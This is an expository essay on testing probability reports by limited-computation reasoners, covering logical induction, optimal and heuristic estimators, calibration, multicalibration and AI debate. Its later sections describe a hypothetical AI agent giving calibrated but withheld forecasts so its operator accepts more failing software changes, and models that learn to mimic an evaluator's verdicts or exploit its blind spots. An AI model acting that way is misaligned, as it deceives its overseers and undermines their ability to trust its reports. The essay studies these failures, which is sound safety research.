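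The prices can also become accurate long before proofs are available. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. For each input n, the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, but checking it means running the program, perhaps for centuries. The price of the nth sentence on day n still approaches 1 as n grows, because otherwise a trader could keep buying these tickets cheaply and collecting as the runs finish.

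If no trader can find a pattern in a sequence of sentences, the price approaches the frequency of true ones. For example, suppose the sentences are "digit number A(n) of π is a 7", where A(n) grows so fast that nobody could compute the digit by day n. If these digits are as unpredictable as they seem, the price approaches 0.10. Each sentence is provable or refutable, so 0.10 is incoherent, just as 1/2 is on the same-digit question.

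Logical inductors also have a property similar to multicalibration. A test can select sentences from a list by any efficient rule, including one that depends continuously on the prices. If the frequency of truth among the selected sentences converges, it matches their average price in the long run. The convergence condition is necessary. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list made of blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, in which the sentences of each block are all true or all false, depending on a distant digit of π. The right price for each sentence is 0.50. But after a block of a billion true sentences, about 90% of the list so far, these prices look badly calibrated.

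The same-digit question fits this framework awkwardly, because a fast program must be able to list the sentences. A program that lists products of two large primes would normally choose the primes first. Some trader can run the same program and keep the primes, so the prices of the sentences on that list approach the right answers instead of 1/2.

### Why no single day's prices are safe

All these results are about the long run. We could replace the first million days of prices with arbitrary numbers and still have a logical inductor, because a trader's gains over a million days are limited. The criterion therefore can't show that any particular report is good.

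We also can't compute how long to wait. Suppose a computable function took any sentence and any threshold below 1, and returned a day after which the sentence's price would stay above the threshold if the sentence were a theorem. We could then search at the same time for a proof and for a threshold that the price falls below after the given day. One search would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem settles below 1. We could therefore decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no algorithm can do.

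The algorithm is also extremely slow because it has to anticipate the orders of more and more traders, which takes more computing time than any one of them needs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents logical induction as a "partial solution", and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Estimates that no efficient procedure can improve

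Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, works with random cases instead of an endless list. In the opening example, a car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number isn't prime. About one in 16 numbers of this size is prime. This one is odd, which doubles the chance, and it isn't divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and 5/4. The result is about 24% (Kosoy gets 22% with coarser rounding). The bet is worth taking at any probability above 1/11, although it loses in this case because 7614829 is 271 × 28099.

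A report of 0.24 is still reasonable because this way of estimating does well over many numbers. Let x be a random case of size k, y its right answer (1 or 0) and f(x) the report. A polynomial-time estimator f is *optimal* if, for every polynomial-time rival g,

$$
\mathbb E[(y-f(x))^2]\le \mathbb E[(y-g(x))^2]+\varepsilon(k),
$$

where ε(k) quickly shrinks towards zero as k grows.

This condition is nearly equivalent to another, that the estimator's errors are uncorrelated with every efficient test. Let c be a polynomial-time test with values between −1 and 1, and let b be its correlation with the errors, E[c(x)(y − f(x))]. As in the multicalibration algorithm, replacing f with f + bc lowers the squared error by at least b². The corrected estimator is efficient too, so if f is optimal, b² can't be more than ε and |b| is at most √ε. For the converse, take any rival g and expand the squares:

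$$
\mathbb E[(y-f)^2]=\mathbb E[(y-g)^2]-\mathbb E[(g-f)^2]+2\,\mathbb E[(g-f)(y-f)].
$$

The difference g − f is an efficient test. If no such test has a correlation above δ, the last term is at most 2δ, so g can improve on f by at most 2δ.

An optimal estimator is therefore multiaccurate, with every polynomial-time function as an auditor and a tolerance that shrinks as the cases get larger. It is also multicalibrated, because an auditor that needs the report can compute it by running the estimator, at least if the estimator uses no random bits. Multicalibration is stronger than multiaccuracy only when the auditors are too small to run the estimator. An optimal estimator also passes the corresponding tests of outcome indistinguishability.

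The same-digit question fits this theory well because its cases are random. If the hardness assumption holds for all polynomial-time algorithms as N grows, it is optimal to report 1/2 when N ends in 1 or 9 and 0 otherwise. A *hard-core predicate* is a yes-or-no property of a hidden input that no efficient algorithm can guess noticeably better than chance from a scrambled version of that input. Kosoy similarly proves that the best efficient estimate for a hard-core predicate is always 1/2.

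### A probability that doesn't depend on belief

Optimal estimators for the same problem nearly agree. If f and g are both optimal, then

$$
\mathbb E[(f-g)^2]=\mathbb E[(f-g)(y-g)]-\mathbb E[(f-g)(y-f)],
$$

and both terms on the right are close to zero, because f − g is an efficient test. This bears on a problem that scoring rules left open, whether a report on the same-digit question should match the right answer or the forecaster's credence. Uniqueness offers a third candidate, the probability that any optimal efficient estimator would report. It depends on the cases and the limit on computation, but not on what anyone believes.

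These probabilities obey many of the usual rules. If two claims can't both be true, the sum of their optimal estimators is an optimal estimator for "one or the other", because the sum of two errors that no test can predict is also unpredictable. Dividing an optimal estimator for "A and B" by one for B gives an optimal estimator for A given B, provided that B isn't too rare. The estimators are also calibrated. If a share α of cases have reports between two values, the frequency of yes answers among those cases also lies between the two values, within a margin of $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}$. With ε = 0.0001 and 1% of the cases, this margin is 0.10.

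If we can efficiently generate random cases together with their answers, an optimal estimator exists under a looser condition on ε. We can do this for the same-digit question by choosing the primes first and then multiplying them. Kosoy's construction runs every program up to a certain short length on a sample of such cases, then uses the program with the lowest squared error. For arbitrary problems, an optimal estimator may need extra information for each size of case, and that information may be impossible to compute.

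Some problems have no optimal estimator without such help. Suppose all cases of the same size have the same answer. Then, at each size, either "always yes" or "always no" is perfect. An optimal estimator must do nearly as well as the better of the two, so it must be right almost every time. If that takes too much computation, no efficient estimator is optimal, including one that always reports 1/2.

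### Best guesses from the arguments so far

Mathematicians often estimate things they can't prove. There are about N/ln N primes up to a large number N, so a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) takes this as a model of reasoning under limited computation. When we know nothing about how two events are related, we multiply their probabilities, and we revise the estimate if someone points out a connection. For example, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, and so more likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

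The researchers, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, want a general algorithm for this. A *heuristic estimator* G takes a mathematical quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and outputs a best guess G(Y | Π). It weighs the arguments it receives, much as a proof checker checks proofs without finding them.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any argument, each of the 20 digits could be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the estimate of Y is 90. Each argument proves the value of one digit.

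| Digits proved so far | Calculation | Estimate of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 × 4.5 | 90 |
| √101 (5) | 5 + 19 × 4.5 | 90.5 |
| √101 and √102 (5, 4) | 9 + 18 × 4.5 | 90 |
| √101 to √104 (5, 4, 1, 9) | 19 + 16 × 4.5 | 91 |
| all 20 | the exact sum | 78 |

The main demand of the 2024 paper is that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. One version, called *iterated estimation*, says that for any smaller set of arguments Π′ contained in Π,

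$$
G\big(G(Y\mid\Pi)\,\big|\,\Pi'\big)=G(Y\mid\Pi').
$$

The best guess about a later estimate is the current estimate. Proving the first digit will move the estimate to a value between 85.5 (if the digit is 0) and 94.5 (if it is 9). The average of the ten possibilities is 90, which is the current estimate. If the average were 92, the current estimate should already be 92. Logical inductors have a similar property in the long run, since their current prices approach their expected future prices.

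Under a second version, *error orthogonality*, the estimator should estimate zero correlation between its error on Y and any estimate it made from some of the same arguments. Otherwise, adding a multiple of that other estimate to its guess for Y would improve the guess, as in the argument for optimal estimators.

### Difficulties with heuristic estimators

An estimator G could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returning its current estimate of Y, without reasoning about its own future behaviour. Satisfying it without this shortcut is difficult, because G is a complicated algorithm and would have to estimate its own output.

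Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider a version that doesn't refer to the estimator's estimates of itself. They draw Y at random from a known distribution and require the estimator's errors to be uncorrelated with a chosen set of predictors. This is essentially multiaccuracy, with the predictors as auditors. They prove that computing an accurate linear estimator can still be #P-hard, even with a few simple predictors, when the quantity to estimate is the average product of several correlated, normally distributed quantities. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Approximate accuracy is feasible under some assumptions about the predictors.

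More arguments don't always improve the estimate. In the table, the first proof moves it from 90 to 90.5, although the right answer is 78. Someone could mislead even a good estimator by choosing which arguments to present. Given only the proofs for √101 and √104, it would estimate 5 + 9 + 18 × 4.5 = 95.

An estimate can also be completely wrong because of a connection that nobody has pointed out. For example, 2 and 3 are the only primes that differ by 1, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Yet the argument about primes that differ by 2 would work equally well for primes that differ by 1, and would assign probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu accept that their probabilities cover only chance, not the possibility of having overlooked something, and they don't require the estimates to be calibrated.

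They listed six desirable properties, including the presumption of independence and respect for proofs, and knew of no estimator that had them all. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, still treats formalising heuristic arguments as an open problem. It also poses the problem of proving a conjecture that much of the approach depends on. The conjecture is a precise form of the idea that every outrageous mathematical coincidence has an explanation.

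### Bets on a few claims at a time

Finite sets of claims allow a simpler standard. Dragonevskiy defines a hierarchy of bettors, in which a bettor at level k can combine tickets on a group of at most k claims linked by a rule of inference. For example, a claim and its negation form a group of two, and two premises and their conclusion form a group of three. No bettor at level k has a guaranteed profit if and only if the prices are *locally consistent*, meaning that the prices within each group are coherent on their own. This follows from applying the usual Dutch book theorem to each group separately, because a bet on k claims pays according to the truth of those claims alone.

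The computation needed to check this grows steeply with k. A thousand claims form about 500,000 pairs, 166 million triples and 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, although the rules of inference may link the claims in only a few of these groups.

Each level can miss an inconsistency that the next one catches. Suppose five tossed coins are arranged in a ring, and each of the five claims "this coin differs from the next" is priced at 0.90. Any four of the claims can be true or false in any combination, so no set of bets on only four of them is sure to win. But the coins must switch between heads and tails an even number of times around the ring, so at most four of the five claims can be true. A bettor who sells a ticket on each claim, paying 1 if the claim is true, collects 4.50 and pays out at most 4, for a sure profit of at least 0.50.

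Joyce's theorem guarantees that more accurate credences exist for any incoherent credences, but a limited reasoner may be unable to find them. Dragonevskiy shows that a similar improvement is available at every level of local consistency, a weaker requirement than coherence. Moving to the nearest locally consistent prices lowers the Brier penalty in every possible world, and the calculation is feasible for small k. In the earlier example with three coins, this lowers all three prices from 0.90 to 2/3. The total penalty falls from 0.83 to 0.67 if two of the claims are true, and from 2.43 to 1.33 if none are. The guarantee doesn't extend to the share of questions a model gets right.

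The result also depends on which rules of inference we include. If the rules don't link the claims "the primes match" and "5 is a square modulo N", then prices of 0.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second pass at every level, even though they fail outcome indistinguishability.

### How the standards differ

| | Object of the test | Tester | When the guarantee holds | Whether coherence follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
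| Logical induction | daily prices of sentences | every polynomial-time trader | in the long run, with no computable deadline | yes, in the limit |
| Optimal estimators | squared error on random cases | every polynomial-time rival | on average, for large enough cases | approximately, for rules that efficient tests can apply |
| Heuristic estimators | whether later revisions are predictable | the estimator itself, or a chosen set of predictors | after any set of arguments, if a suitable estimator exists | partly, since estimates must add up and respect any proofs supplied |
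| Bounded bettors | prices of up to k linked claims | every bettor limited to k claims | at once, for the prices in hand | only within each group |

For a system that answers many similar questions, optimal estimators are the most useful of these standards. They apply to finite computations and directly limit error, and an auditor can look for violations by training a rival estimator on cases with known answers. As with multicalibration, failing to find a better rival doesn't prove that none exists. Bounded bettors are the easiest to apply because they don't require known answers, but they can't detect reports that are consistently wrong.

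None of the four standards settles whether 0.9 was a good probability for the Riemann hypothesis. A logical inductor can give it any price on a given day. For a single question with a fixed answer, either always reporting 1 or always reporting 0 has no error, so 0.9 is never optimal. Kosoy doubts that probabilities for such conjectures are meaningful, partly because nobody knows in advance how long it would take to settle a bet on one. A heuristic estimator might well have output a number very close to 1, as it would for the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A mathematician who said 0.9 was presumably allowing for an overlooked connection, which heuristic estimators don't do. Bettors who can bet only on a claim and its negation would accept 0.9 and 0.1, but also 0.2 and 0.8. To judge the report by outcomes, we would have to treat it as one of many, for example by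 checking how often conjectures turned out to be true when that mathematician gave them a probability of about 0.9.

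## What passing such tests cannot show

Suppose a model can factor N quickly but still reports a probability of 1/2 when N ends in 1 or 9 and 0 otherwise, as a reasoner who could read only the last digit would. A test that cannot factor N will not refute these reports, even though the model has the right answer every time.

### Withheld knowledge

A proper scoring rule would reward this model for more informative reports. Its average Brier penalty is 1/8, and reporting the right answers would reduce that to 0. Outcome indistinguishability sets only a minimum standard, with no reward for exceeding it.

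Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating* (2023), explain the difference by splitting the Brier score into two parts. Calibration error compares each reported value with how often the answer was yes when the forecaster reported it. *Refinement* measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same report. In their example, it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days has a calibration error of 0, as does one who always says 50%, but their refinement scores are 0 and 0.25. The withholding model's entire penalty of 1/8 comes from refinement, which a calibration test does not measure.

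An expert can also gain by withholding what it knows. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) finds that an expert who knows the true probabilities and has to pass a calibration test can earn more from some untruthful forecasts that also pass. For example, suppose an AI agent knows which 30 of 100 proposed software changes will work, and its operator accepts any change with a reported probability of at least 0.5. If the agent honestly reports 1 for the changes that will work and 0 for the rest, the operator accepts 30 changes. If it instead reports 0.5 for those 30 and for 30 others that will fail, and 0 for the remaining 40, its reports are still perfectly calibrated, but the operator accepts 60 changes.

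The best reply is to use tests as strong as the model. If the model can factor N with a circuit of a certain size, then the class of all slightly larger circuits includes a distinguisher that factors N and refutes the reports. But an auditor has to find that distinguisher, perhaps by training a copy of the model to predict the original's errors. If the copy fails, the auditor can't tell whether the original is unable to factor N or the training failed to bring out that ability. The Brier score doesn't settle this either, because 1/8 is also the best score an honest reasoner can get without factoring N.

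### Passing without knowing anything

A forecaster can also pass some tests without having any knowledge to withhold. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra consider someone who gives a probability of rain each day and has to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather. Any deterministic method can fail, because if it rains on exactly those days when the forecast is below 50%, every forecast will differ from the actual frequency of rain by at least 50 percentage points. But Foster and Vohra prove that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can be calibrated on every possible sequence without knowing any meteorology.

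One simple method uses only the forecasts 0%, 2%, 4% and so on. Suppose it has rained on more than 61% of the days with a forecast of 60%, and on less than 61% of the days with a forecast of 62%. Today the forecaster picks one of these two at random. Rain would worsen the record for 60% if that was the forecast, or improve the record for 62% if that was. A dry day would do the opposite. With the right odds, the expected harm and benefit cancel whether or not it rains, so large errors can't build up, provided that the weather doesn't depend on today's random choice.

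Unless some forecast already has an accurate record and is safe to use again, the forecaster can always find two neighboring forecasts where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. A forecast of 0% can't have been followed by too little rain, and a forecast of 100% can't have been followed by too much, so the records must switch from too much rain to too little somewhere between them.

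Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extends the result far beyond calibration. The extended result applies to any test that ends after a fixed number of days and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. A forecaster who knows nothing can randomize its forecasts so that it also has at least a 95% chance of passing, on every sequence of outcomes. The proof uses a game against an opponent who controls the weather. If the opponent had to announce the probabilities first, the forecaster could copy them and have at least a 95% chance of passing. By a minimax theorem, the order of play doesn't matter in this game, so some random strategy guarantees the same chance without the announcement.

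Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) point out in *A nonmanipulable test* that this makes it hard to hire an expert. Suppose a contract pays 1 for a set of forecasts and imposes a penalty of 10 if they fail the test. An ignorant forecaster who passes 95% of the time expects to gain 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and so accepts. A penalty above 20 would deter this forecaster, but it might also deter an expert, who could fail just as often.

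A forecaster who starts out ignorant can still pass a calibration test when groups are added to it. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, cite efficient methods for making multicalibrated forecasts on arbitrary sequences. But the groups determine what the forecaster has to learn to pass. If it rains every other day and the groups include odd days and even days, the forecaster can pass in the long run only by learning to make useful forecasts, near 100% for rainy days and near 0% for dry ones.

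All these methods require each outcome to be revealed before the next forecast. A language model that answers a batch of questions without feedback can't use them, but a system that adjusts the model's reports as results come in could.

Sandroni's theorem also doesn't apply to every distinguisher, because it covers only tests that accept the true probabilities in every possible world. Such a test can't reject forecasts merely because they give two groups different rates of positive outcomes, since in some worlds the rates really do differ. Dwork and colleagues contrast this with a distinguisher that compares the two groups' rates and can detect that they are equal in the real outcomes but different in the modelled ones.

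### Tests that an ignorant forecaster fails

Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. It requires a complete theory in advance, with a probability for every day after every possible history, including histories that never occur. The tester then chooses a set of sequences that are extremely unlikely under the theory. A correct theory passes with probability 1, but the tester can spread these sequences so widely that any random way of choosing a theory is certain to fail on some of them. Even so, for any finite list of ways the weather might work, an ignorant forecaster can be almost certain to pass whichever is true.

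Shmaya (2008) proves that an ignorant forecaster can pass essentially any test that uses only the actual forecasts and outcomes. But if the order of the outcomes carries no information, as when cases are drawn at random from a single population, *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs such a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be confident of passing. The usual setting for multicalibration meets this condition.

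Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, object that earlier tests of this kind, which need complete theories, are computationally infeasible. They instead limit the computing power of both the test and the forecaster. In one of their tests, the outcomes may spell out a number in binary, followed by a list of its prime factors. The forecaster fails only if the list is correct and the forecaster, after seeing the number, gave that list a probability below some threshold, such as 0.05.

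A forecaster who knows the true probabilities fails less than 5% of the time, because failure requires an event with a probability below 0.05. An ignorant forecaster who wants to be safe on every sequence must give the correct factors of every number a probability of at least 0.05. Anyone could then factor a number by drawing lists at random from the forecasts and multiplying them out, which would take at most about 20 attempts on average. So if factoring is hard, nobody could run the ignorant forecaster in Sandroni's theorem, even though it exists.

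The test runs in time proportional to the length of the record. Fortnow and Vohra also give an equally fast test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving every problem that needs a moderate amount of memory, however long the solution takes. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (V'yugin, 2008) similarly proves that no single randomised method works against all efficient checking rules. These results have limited practical value. The factoring test passes every forecaster on records that don't encode factors, such as weather records.

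Comparing forecasters with each other is more practical. Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, since anyone can make the calibration part of it small. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a test by Feinberg and Stewart that sorts the days by the forecasts of all the experts. If one expert says 70% and another says 40% on the same set of days, the frequency of rain can't match both. An expert who knows the true probabilities passes with probability 1. An ignorant expert tested alongside an informed one can pass only in a set of worlds that is small in a topological sense.

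### When two passing predictors disagree

Two predictors can pass the same tests and still give different predictions for individual cases. On the same-digit question, a predictor that gives the right answers and one that reports 1/2 or 0 both pass every test that can't factor N, although they differ by 1/2 on half the cases. Similarly, a lender might reject an applicant because of one model when an equally well-supported model would have led it to approve the loan.

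Roth and colleagues show how to turn the disagreement into a new test. They take the cases where the two reports differ by more than ε and separate those where the first predictor's report is higher from those where it is lower. In each set, the two average reports differ by more than ε, so at least one of them misses the actual frequency by more than ε/2. Measuring the frequency in the larger set shows which predictor is wrong there. Adding the difference between that frequency and the predictor's average report to each of its reports in the set then lowers its Brier score.

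Suppose two models give average repayment probabilities of 0.70 and 0.40 to the same tenth of loan applicants, and 45% of these applicants repay. The first model's average is 0.25 too high. Lowering each of its reports on this group by 0.25 reduces its overall Brier score by 0.1 × 0.25² = 0.00625 and leaves the two averages 0.05 apart.

If the predictors disagree by more than ε on a share α of all cases, each such correction lowers one predictor's Brier score by at least

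$$
\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\alpha\varepsilon^2}{8}.
$$

As with the multicalibration algorithm, the process therefore has to stop, and it stops only when the predictors agree to within ε on all but a share α of cases. With ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and starting scores of at most 0.25, the version in the paper, which rounds its corrections, needs at most 16,000 corrections. The number of cases required doesn't depend on how complicated the models are, and it grows roughly as 1/(α³ε²), which is 800,000 here before constant and logarithmic factors.

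This procedure could also expose the model that withholds the factors of N, if a second model gave the right answers. Whenever the second model reports 1, the answer is yes, but the first model reports 1/2. The second model's reports are therefore a test that can factor N. But two models that withhold the same information will never give different reports about it.

Roth and colleagues accept this limit, writing "Agreement is Guaranteed; Not Truth". They compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time. Nobody could tell these worlds apart from a record of the weather, and two forecasters who always say 50% will agree in both.

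The agreement also leaves out a few cases. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who is among the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They can't say which report is right for Kasey. But because there are few such people, an institution could refer them to a panel of experts or act on whichever report favours them more. This is a reasonable answer for a lender, but it helps less with a question that matters because it is unusual.

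### Single reports and new populations

Kasey's difficulty is general, because all these guarantees concern averages over a population. A good record on other questions can't show that 0.7 was the right probability that a particular treaty would last ten years.

The averages can become wrong if the population changes. Suppose the person setting the same-digit question starts using only primes that end in 1. Every N then ends in 1 and every answer is yes, but the predictor that uses the last digit still reports 1/2. The mix of numbers has changed, although the right answer for each N has not.

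Multicalibration protects against some changes of this kind, and even multiaccuracy is enough to keep the average report accurate. Let w(x) be the number of times more common case x is in the new population than in the old one. If the relationship between cases and outcomes stays the same, then

$$
\mathbb E_{\text{new}}[\,y-f(x)\,]=\mathbb E_{\text{old}}[\,w(x)\,(y-f(x))\,].
$$

If w is at most W and w/W is one of the auditors, multiaccuracy with tolerance γ limits the average error in the new population to γW. For example, if medical questions grow from 10% to 40% of all questions, w is 4 for medical questions and 2/3 for the rest. A tolerance of 0.01 in the old population then guarantees an average error of at most 0.04 in the new one.

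Nobody has to predict the change, as long as the class of auditors includes the right w. *HappyMap* (2023) credits this result to Kim and colleagues, who call the property *universal adaptability*. The usual alternative, reweighting the old data to resemble the new population, requires a sample from that population. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites evidence that multicalibrated predictors perform about as well as reweighting, and often better.

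The protection does not cover the change in the primes. In that example, w is 16 if both primes end in 1 and 0 otherwise. Anyone who could compute w for an N that ends in 1 could do better than 1/2 on the same-digit question, so no feasible auditor can compute it. If the change had only made numbers ending in 9 more common, w would depend on the last digit alone, and the reports would still be accurate on average.

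The relationship between cases and outcomes can also change, for instance when a new drug reduces the risk of death for patients with the same records. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) shows that protection against this requires auditors whose weights depend on the outcome as well as the case. These auditors must include the function that gives the relative frequency of each combination of case and outcome in the new population. This is demanding because whoever chooses the auditors has to anticipate how the relationship might change.

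If a kind of question never appears among the checked cases, as is true of latent questions, w is infinite for it and the bound γW guarantees nothing.

### Questions that nobody can check

Friedl and colleagues analyse latent questions with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others, with separate nodes for an agent's decisions and for the reward it receives in training. In their main example, an AI system receives a weather report with the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects all three measurements, so the system may be able to infer from them whether the sun was shining. The developers see the same measurements and can reward correct answers about temperature. But they have no record of sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

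The developers also want honest answers about sunshine. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world. Their theorems therefore concern plain assertions, not reported probabilities.

Friedl and colleagues also consider an evaluator who rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess. Suppose a system learns to judge whether code is correct, and the engineer evaluating its answers is right about every training example. After training, the system receives code with a subtle bug that the engineer would miss. An honest system would call the code incorrect. An *evaluation simulator*, their term for a system that gives whatever verdict the engineer would give, would call it correct. Both systems would have given the same answers throughout training and earned the same rewards.

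Their impossibility theorem applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. It also assumes that the training method doesn't favour any one agent over another if both behave optimally in training. The proof compares two goals, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator. Exactly the same behaviour is optimal for both goals in training, so feedback on behaviour can't favour one over the other. Even with perfect feedback, such training may therefore produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

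Imperfect feedback can reward dishonesty. If the engineer regularly overlooks one type of bug during training, and the system can predict this, it earns more reward by calling code with that bug correct than by being honest. Friedl and colleagues prove that every optimal agent is then dishonest. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the system can't learn to exploit them.

Tests that need outcomes share the main limit. Let y be the true answer and z the evaluator's verdict. If they are equal in every checked case, then for every auditor c

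$$
\mathbb E[\,c(x,f(x))\,(y-f(x))\,]=\mathbb E[\,c(x,f(x))\,(z-f(x))\,].
$$

The tests are therefore the same whether f is meant to predict the truth or the verdict. A predictor that has learned to estimate how likely the engineer is to approve code could pass all of them and still report 0.95 for new code that has only a 0.10 chance of being correct.

The record doesn't contain the right answers to latent questions, so more computing power doesn't help the tests. It would help with the withheld factors, where the record contained the right answers but the tests were too weak to use them. A distinguisher that can read the model's code still lacks the right answers to latent questions. Consistency checks don't need outcomes, but an evaluation simulator passes them whenever the evaluator's verdicts are consistent.

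The impossibility theorem shows that training on behaviour can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. Real training methods favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Honest answers may be easier or harder to learn than a detailed imitation of the evaluator. The theorem also doesn't cover training that uses a network's internal activations, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for further work.

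Developers can also reduce the number of latent questions. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. The same-digit question isn't latent even for numbers that nobody can factor, because whoever drew the primes knows the answer. Developers can also plant subtle bugs in code and record their locations. But planted bugs may differ from natural ones, so a model that reports planted bugs accurately may still give the engineer's verdict on natural bugs.

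## A debate protocol that uses indistinguishability in place of belief

People may be able to check a small part of an answer even when they can't check all of it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *AI debate*, a training method based on this idea. One AI system defends an answer, another looks for flaws, and they narrow their disagreement until a human judge can settle it. For example, the first system might write a large change to a program, and the second might object that one function returns the wrong value. If the dispute narrows to how a library behaves, the judge only has to look up which version the program uses. Debate could bring some latent questions within reach of human feedback.

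### Flaws that nobody can find

The original theory of debate assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

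For example, let N be the product of two secret 1,024-bit primes. Both debaters can quickly tell with a standard test that N isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime because it has no factor between 2 and √N, then splits this range into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. Exactly one of these subclaims is false. The honest debater has to choose one to challenge, and the dishonest debater then splits that interval into ten again. A debater who could always choose the right interval would find the factor in about 300 rounds. Since nobody can factor N, the honest debater almost certainly challenges a true claim at some point and loses.

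Judges can't solve this by distrusting every long argument, because a dishonest debater can also accuse a long, correct argument of containing an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the prime number example would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain why factors are harder to find than mistakes in a proof. But they could construct less obvious examples for every physics question they studied. To construct one, they pick a related subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that this subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed enough falsehoods to support almost anything.

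### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules so that nobody has to find the flaw. One system, the *prover*, splits a claim into q subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low.

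In the example, q is 10. Suppose that, as far as anyone can tell, each interval is equally likely to contain the factor. The estimator gives each subclaim a 1/10 chance of being false, and so a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one and calls 0.9 too low, it gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Its expected gain is

$$0.9\times 0.1-0.1\times 0.9=0.$$

Claiming that 0.9 is too high also gains nothing on average. The same is true for any q, because a gain of 1/q with probability 1 − 1/q cancels a loss of 1 − 1/q with probability 1/q. Only a prover with some idea of where the factor lies can expect to gain.

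The estimator's probabilities also have to reflect how the subclaims depend on each other. If it treated them as independent, the chance that all ten are true would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which contradicts the near-zero probability it gives to N being prime. Its joint distribution should instead make exactly one subclaim false, with each equally likely to be the false one. These probabilities only have to be good enough that the prover can't distinguish the right answers from answers sampled from the distribution, so the estimator doesn't need a belief about any particular interval. This is outcome indistinguishability with distinguishers limited to the prover's abilities.

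### The protocol step by step

The full protocol has d rounds. A rule agreed in advance determines whether a claim is true based on whether its subclaims are true. The rule might require all or most of them to be true. A number ρ, defined in the next subsection, sets the stakes.

The prover starts by answering the main question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw then picks yes or no with that probability, and the prover earns a small bonus of $1/\rho^{d+1}$ if the draw matches its answer. Each round k, counting down from d to 1, then goes as follows:

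1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability p for the current claim is too low (s = 1), too high (s = −1) or about right (s = 0).
2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw picks a combination with those probabilities, and the agreed rule turns it into a verdict v on the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
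5. The prover gains $s(v-p)/\rho^k$, and the estimator loses the same amount.
6. The prover chooses one subclaim as the claim for the next round.

After round 1, the prover again says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. A human judges the last subclaim, and the prover gains s(v − p), where v is now the human's verdict.

Until that last step, the prover profits from the estimator's incoherence, as the bettor does in a Dutch book. If the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.8 but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.5, a prover who says "too high" gains 0.3/$\rho^k$ on average. An estimator can avoid these losses if its probabilities are wrong but consistent with each other, but the human's verdict then exposes the error.

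### How much doubt an argument can survive

The estimator's reply to the false argument also works against some true ones. Suppose N is prime, and an honest prover gives the argument about ten intervals. The estimator can report that N isn't prime and again give each interval a 1/10 chance of containing a factor. These probabilities are consistent, and each is off by only 0.1. The protocol can't distinguish this case from the dishonest one, so it rejects both arguments. An honest prover therefore needs an argument whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its steps change slightly.

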